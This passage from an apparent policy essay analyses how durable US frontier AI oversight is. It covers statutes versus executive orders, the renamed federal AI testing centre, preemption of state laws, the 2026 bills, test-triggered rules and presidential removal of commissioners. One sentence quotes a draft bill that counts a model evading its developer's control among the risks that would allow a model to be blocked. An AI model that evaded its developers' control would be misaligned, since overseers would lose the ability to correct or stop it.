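| Neglect to enforce a statute | The president | 1/2 |
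| Repeal a statute | The president, House and Senate | 1/8 |
| Hold up an agency's annual budget | Any one of the three | 7/8 |

One party wins the presidency, House and Senate together more often than independence implies, partly because the same voters choose presidents and members of Congress, often on the same day. Since 1993 one party has controlled all three in 7 of 17 two-year Congresses, or 41%, compared with the 25% the model predicts. That raises a statute's average exposure to either party from 12.5% to about 21%.

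But Senate rules make an agency harder to abolish. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a vote. The only party to hold the presidency, the House and 60 Senate seats at once since 1993 is the Democrats, for a few months in 2009 and 2010. Budget bills can avoid the filibuster, though, and Republicans used one to cut the consumer bureau's funding. The 7/8 estimate for budgets is also too pessimistic, because Congress often continues last year's spending when it can't agree on a new budget. An opposing party that controls one chamber is more likely to freeze an agency's budget than to abolish the agency.

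The risk also grows with each presidential term. Over three terms, the chance of at least one hostile president is 1 − (1/2)³, or 7/8. A hostile party never holds full control during a term if the president is friendly, or if the president is hostile but neither of the term's two Congresses is hostile in both chambers. The probability of this is 1/2 + 1/2 × (3/4)² = 78% for one term and 48% for three. Even with a statute, there is therefore about a one-in-two chance that a hostile party will take full control within twelve years.

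A party that could undo a rule may choose not to. The model measures only the opportunity to undo a rule, and what has happened to American AI policy since 2025 suggests that motive can matter more.

### One order and two institutes

President Biden's October 2023 order on reporting safety tests lasted less than 15 months. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to make the reports routine but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order.

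By contrast, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 is still law. Congress passed it as part of the annual defence bill, according to the House Science Committee (2026), and it has outlasted two changes of president. It is easy to keep because it coordinates government research and places no requirements on AI companies.

The American AI Safety Institute survived a change of government even though no statute backed it. The Commerce Department created it in November 2023 at Biden's direction and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained at the time that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but the centre kept its agreements with companies to test their models.

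Industry support probably helped. Technology companies gained a government partner that could examine their models for security problems but could not block their sale. When the centre's name changed, a large trade association praised the emphasis on voluntary testing and asked the administration to fund the centre adequately, CIO Dive reported. This is a small example of policy feedback, though the companies were defending a body with no power over them.

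The centre's independence fared worse. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that after Anthropic's Mythos model showed a striking ability to carry out cyberattacks in April 2026, the White House, which had dismissed such dangers for months, changed its attitude. Government testing then became important enough for officials to fight over. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited reports that the White House had fired the centre's head in April and that another head had resigned in July. Officials also told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

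The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By November the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, still describes the centre's agreements with companies as voluntary (*Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

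The centre had survived and kept its access to models, but it had lost much of its freedom to tell the public what it found. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the centre's duties were not written into law, and that more money alone might not give it the authority to carry them out.

Britain's institute survived its change of government more easily. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in November 2023. Labour won the election of July 2024, kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in early 2025. It was not established by statute either, but a statute offers less protection in Britain, where a government with a majority in the House of Commons can repeal almost any law. In the model above, an order and a statute in Britain would both be at risk half the time. The institute survived because Labour wanted it. It also had a much larger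 budget than the American centre and specialist staff whom Labour would have struggled to replace.

### Washington against the states

Federal preemption blocks or overrides state laws. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to preempt state AI regulation with a ten-year moratorium. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* explains that a Senate committee made compliance a condition of receiving federal broadband money so that the proposal would fit into a budget bill. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

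In December 2025 Trump tried again to block state AI laws, this time with an executive order. It told the Justice Department to challenge the laws in court and the Commerce Department to use broadband money as leverage. A president cannot override a state law by order. That power belongs to Congress and to agencies acting under its laws, so the states were free to continue. New York's governor signed the state's frontier AI law just over a week later. By October 2026 California, New York and Illinois all had frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

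Some Republican states resisted too. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida said an executive order could not preempt state legislation and kept pressing for AI rules of his own. In Utah, a Republican legislator proposed safety plans for frontier developers. The bill stalled after the White House told the legislature that it opposed it, so political pressure held up state legislation that the order could not preempt by law. State politicians who doubt that AI is powerful can still resent being overruled by Washington, which makes states' rights a useful basis for an alliance with them.

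Federal proposals have become less hostile to state laws since the 2025 moratorium, the first entry in the table. The June 2026 entry was a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It could have displaced all three states' frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Policy Gradients describes the July bill that grew out of the June draft, and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes the September draft.

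| Date | Proposal | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Senate version of the moratorium | States that want broadband money must not regulate AI for ten years |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Overrides some state AI laws for three years |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Takes precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models |
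| September 2026 | Senate draft | Overrides state AI laws, but lets Washington block unsafe models |
| December 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | Leave stronger state laws in force |

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a safety group, said in June that "a national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to ArcaMax. Bullock called the June draft the best federal safety framework so far, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

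Durability is another reason to be wary of preemption. Suppose three state laws each have a 30% chance of repeal or neglect over ten years, independently of one another. The chance that all three fail is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If there is also a 20% chance that Congress overrides all three, the chance of losing every law rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027, or about 22%. Nearly all of that risk comes from Congress. A strong federal law that replaced the state laws would give broader protection while it lasted, but a single hostile president could stop enforcing it everywhere.

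### Three bills in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had proposed by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who evaluates models | How the government could stop a model | Republican backers |
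|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent organisations | A blocking power, without binding federal safety standards | None |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | No release without approval | None |
| SAFE AI Act (Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government staff placed inside companies | The commerce secretary could block a release, and could issue emergency halts almost at once | One |

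The FRONTIER Act had lost its formal Republican support. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the July version (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). Trahan was still talking to Obernolte in December, but he had not formally joined the new version. The SAFE AI Act's one Republican, Maloy of Utah, gave two reasons for the bill that don't require a view about how capable AI will become: it would bring in outside experts to check companies' work, and it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

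All three bills put the main powers in a department whose head the president can fire. Repeal would be difficult, but a hostile president could appoint someone who never blocks anything. One provision of the SAFE AI Act depends less on the president. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and courts would enforce that liability whoever was president. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that liability for severe harm would attach consequences to the other obligations in an earlier framework.

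The SAFE AI Act's timing is another weakness, because most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. Bills lapse when a Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in 2027, when Democrats control both chambers. If Trump signed it in July 2027, most of it would take effect in January 2029, when the next president takes office. Companies would have had little time to adjust to the rules, and a new administration could easily postpone them.

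Many bills never get that far. As of September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committees over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

In the meantime, the administration relied on an agreement under which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX were to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and meet further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The agreement is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report that appears in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Any of the companies or the next president could drop it, although that would be harder once auditors had worked inside the companies for two years.

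### Rules that wait for a test result

A law can require companies to test their models for particular abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and impose stricter rules only if a test finds one. People who disagree about whether AI will ever have such abilities can all accept this law, since doubters expect the strict rules never to apply and believers expect that they will.

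Someone who wants a rule's benefits to exceed its costs will accept unconditional precautions if *p* × *B* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that a model has the dangerous ability, *B* is the damage that precautions would prevent if it does, and *C* is the cost of the precautions. They will accept a rule that requires precautions only after a test finds the ability, if *p* × (*B* − *C*) is greater than *T*, the cost of the test.

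Suppose *B* is $5 billion, *C* is $500 million and *T* is $10 million. Unconditional precautions are then worthwhile only to people who put the probability of the danger above 500 ÷ 5,000, or 10%. The conditional rule is worthwhile to anyone who puts it above 10 ÷ 4,500, or 1 in 450 (about 0.22%). Many people who think the danger is far-fetched would still put its probability above 1 in 450.

This assumes that everyone trusts the test. Suppose a doubter suspects that the testers want more power and, when there is no danger, would report one half the time. If each false alarm costs $500 million in useless precautions, the doubter's break-even probability rises from 0.22% to about 5.5%. Distrust of the testers therefore removes most of the political advantage, even though the doubter's opinion of AI has not changed.

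People who doubt the danger of AI often distrust the testers. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, considers the odds of an AI catastrophe fairly low and prefers to rely on existing laws. Lorica still thinks it is practical, at least in principle, to make companies evaluate internal models before using them to develop new ones, but questions who would set the criteria and decide that a model was safe enough. Democrats could ask the same about a testing centre whose staff report to Trump's White House.

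Thresholds for blocking a model are another source of dispute. In October Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Even if a test shows that a model helps with a step in making a weapon, someone must judge whether that makes more than 50 casualties foreseeable and imminent, and a company with billions at stake will hire lawyers to dispute that judgement.

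Small differences in wording can also change which incidents a law covers. State frontier laws count only deaths, injuries and damage that arise from a single incident, while the June federal draft left out that condition, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. If the threshold were 50 casualties, three linked attacks that injured 20 people each could count under a definition like the federal one but not under the states'.

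Testing costs money even when it finds nothing. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a requirement to test before release is only as strong as the agency's capacity, so the agency needs enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier model. At $10 million a test, five companies each releasing four new models a year would need $200 million of testing annually. If the tests found no dangerous capabilities for several years, people who doubt AI's capabilities would see the spending as waste, even if others defended it as insurance. A single hostile chamber could then damage the programme through the annual budget.

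The bargain also gets harder to strike as AI improves. Some models can already exploit critical security flaws, so someone who follows the evidence can no longer expect that a rule about cyberattacks will never take effect. Doubters will probably be most willing to accept a rule that takes effect only after a certain test result when it covers abilities that no model has yet shown. Negotiators would have to agree on the tests and thresholds before either side knows the results.

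### Commissions after Trump v. Slaughter

Most voters tell pollsters they would like a bipartisan agency to regulate AI. The obvious American model is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. It typically has five members, three from the president's party and two from the other. A 1914 law allowed presidents to dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935.

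FTC commissioners no longer have that protection. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He gave no legal cause, and Slaughter was told only that her service did not fit the administration's priorities (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that limits on removing FTC commissioners violate the separation of powers, and it overruled its 1935 decision in *Humphrey's Executor* (Venable, *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners*, 2026).

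The court treated the central bank differently. In a separate, narrow ruling, it found that the administration had not let a Federal Reserve director argue her case before Trump fired her, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. A new AI regulator with power to license or halt models would resemble the FTC much more than the central bank, so the president could almost certainly dismiss its members at will.

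Congress can still require party balance on a commission by law, but that rule limits whom a president may appoint and doesn't stop the president from firing members of the other party. At an earlier stage of the case, Justice Elena Kagan warned that a president might extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. A commissioner who votes to halt a model that the president wants released can now expect to lose the job.

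Congress could respond by changing what happens when the commission does nothing. For example, a law could bar the release of any model that fails a specified test unless commissioners from both parties vote to allow it. A president who emptied the opposition's seats would then be blocking the release of those models. This would protect the rule from neglect, but companies would fight it hard, and a president could stop a disliked company's product by leaving seats vacant.

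Congress could instead create a testing body of its own, outside the president's control. The Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so this body could test models and publish the results but could not license the models. It would also depend entirely on Congress for its budget, as the Office of Technology Assessment did.

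### States, foreign governments and outside evaluators

The laws in California, New York and Illinois do not depend on who is president, unless Congress preempts them. Democrats have held California's governorship and legislature since 2011, so its law is at little risk from a change of party in the state. California also matters more than most states because several frontier companies have their headquarters there. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements its law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

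The state laws are durable partly because they require little. The Carnegie Endowment found that after California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, legislators in several states shifted from liability towards transparency. Developers have to publish their safety plans, but in most cases they can write the plans themselves and release a model even if it worries outsiders.

Foreign rules add another layer of oversight, because a change of government in Washington does not repeal them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, obliges the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees signs of agreement among states and other countries that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state rules and international summits have turned towards investment. A company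 that already writes a safety plan to comply with EU law has less reason to resist writing one for California. But European officials have little power over a system that an American company uses internally and never sells in Europe, and an American president can threaten tariffs to weaken European enforcement.

Outside evaluators could become the organised defenders that frontier AI oversight lacks. If a law required independent testing, testing firms would hire staff, build laboratories and lobby against repeal, just as accountants have reason to defend the law that requires audits. The idea has broad support. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) calls for truly independent monitors within AI companies, and Anthropic's draft bill relied on evaluators who register with the Commerce Department.

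Private evaluators have an advantage in durability because a president can't dismiss them, but they depend on companies for access unless a law guarantees it. Payment is the main difficulty. Under Anthropic's draft, companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, but an evaluator would still know that the company could hire somebody else the next year. The regulator could reduce that pressure by assigning evaluators and setting their fees. The Institute for Security and Technology questions whether a private evaluation industry is necessary, since there are only about five frontier companies and government testers might be faster and more independent.

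### The case against making rules hard to undo

Rules that are hard to undo are also hard to correct. Biden's order applied its reporting requirement to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which was a sensible sign of a powerful model in 2023. Developers have since learned to get much more ability from the same amount of training, so a law that fixed this threshold would miss some dangerous models. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verifiers, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work".

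An expiry date would force Congress to review the rules, but it would also make the law easier to lose. A statute that lasts until repealed is at risk when all three institutions are hostile, which happens 1/8 of the time, while one that Congress must renew is at risk when any of them is hostile, which happens 7/8 of the time. Congress would do better to put the duty to test in a permanent law and let the regulator revise the numbers, though a hostile regulator could then set them too high for the duty to have any effect.

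Permanence is an even bigger problem when the law is weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the company's draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than before, and that passing it could forestall stronger regulation while the risks grow. Politicians could say they had dealt with AI. But a weak law can also be a first step, because it creates an office with staff and evaluators who may ask for more. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the law blocks states from going further.

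Rules can also favour large companies. A compliance cost of $10 million a year would be 20% of revenue for a company that earns $50 million, but 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion. The June federal draft required safety frameworks only from developers with revenue above $500 million, for which the same cost would be less than 2% of revenue. That threshold protects small companies, but a small company could still train a dangerous model. Support from established companies helps a law last, but it is also a reason to check whether the law protects them from competition.

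Advocates may also overrate the need for support from both parties. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010 without any Republican votes. Republicans failed to repeal it in 2017, when they controlled the presidency and both chambers. By then, about 20 million people had gained insurance through it. Republicans passed their 2017 tax cuts without Democratic votes, and Democrats left most of them in place when they held full control in 2021 and 2022. The 1986 tax reform eroded even though both parties had supported it.

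Other party-line laws have not lasted as well. Democrats passed large subsidies for clean energy in 2022, and in 2025 Republicans ended many of them early, although much of the money had gone to Republican districts. The health insurance law had millions of beneficiaries who knew what they would lose. A testing law passed by Democrats alone would have no such group to protect it, so it would depend more on evaluators, companies that had already complied, and Republicans who saw no reason to repeal it.
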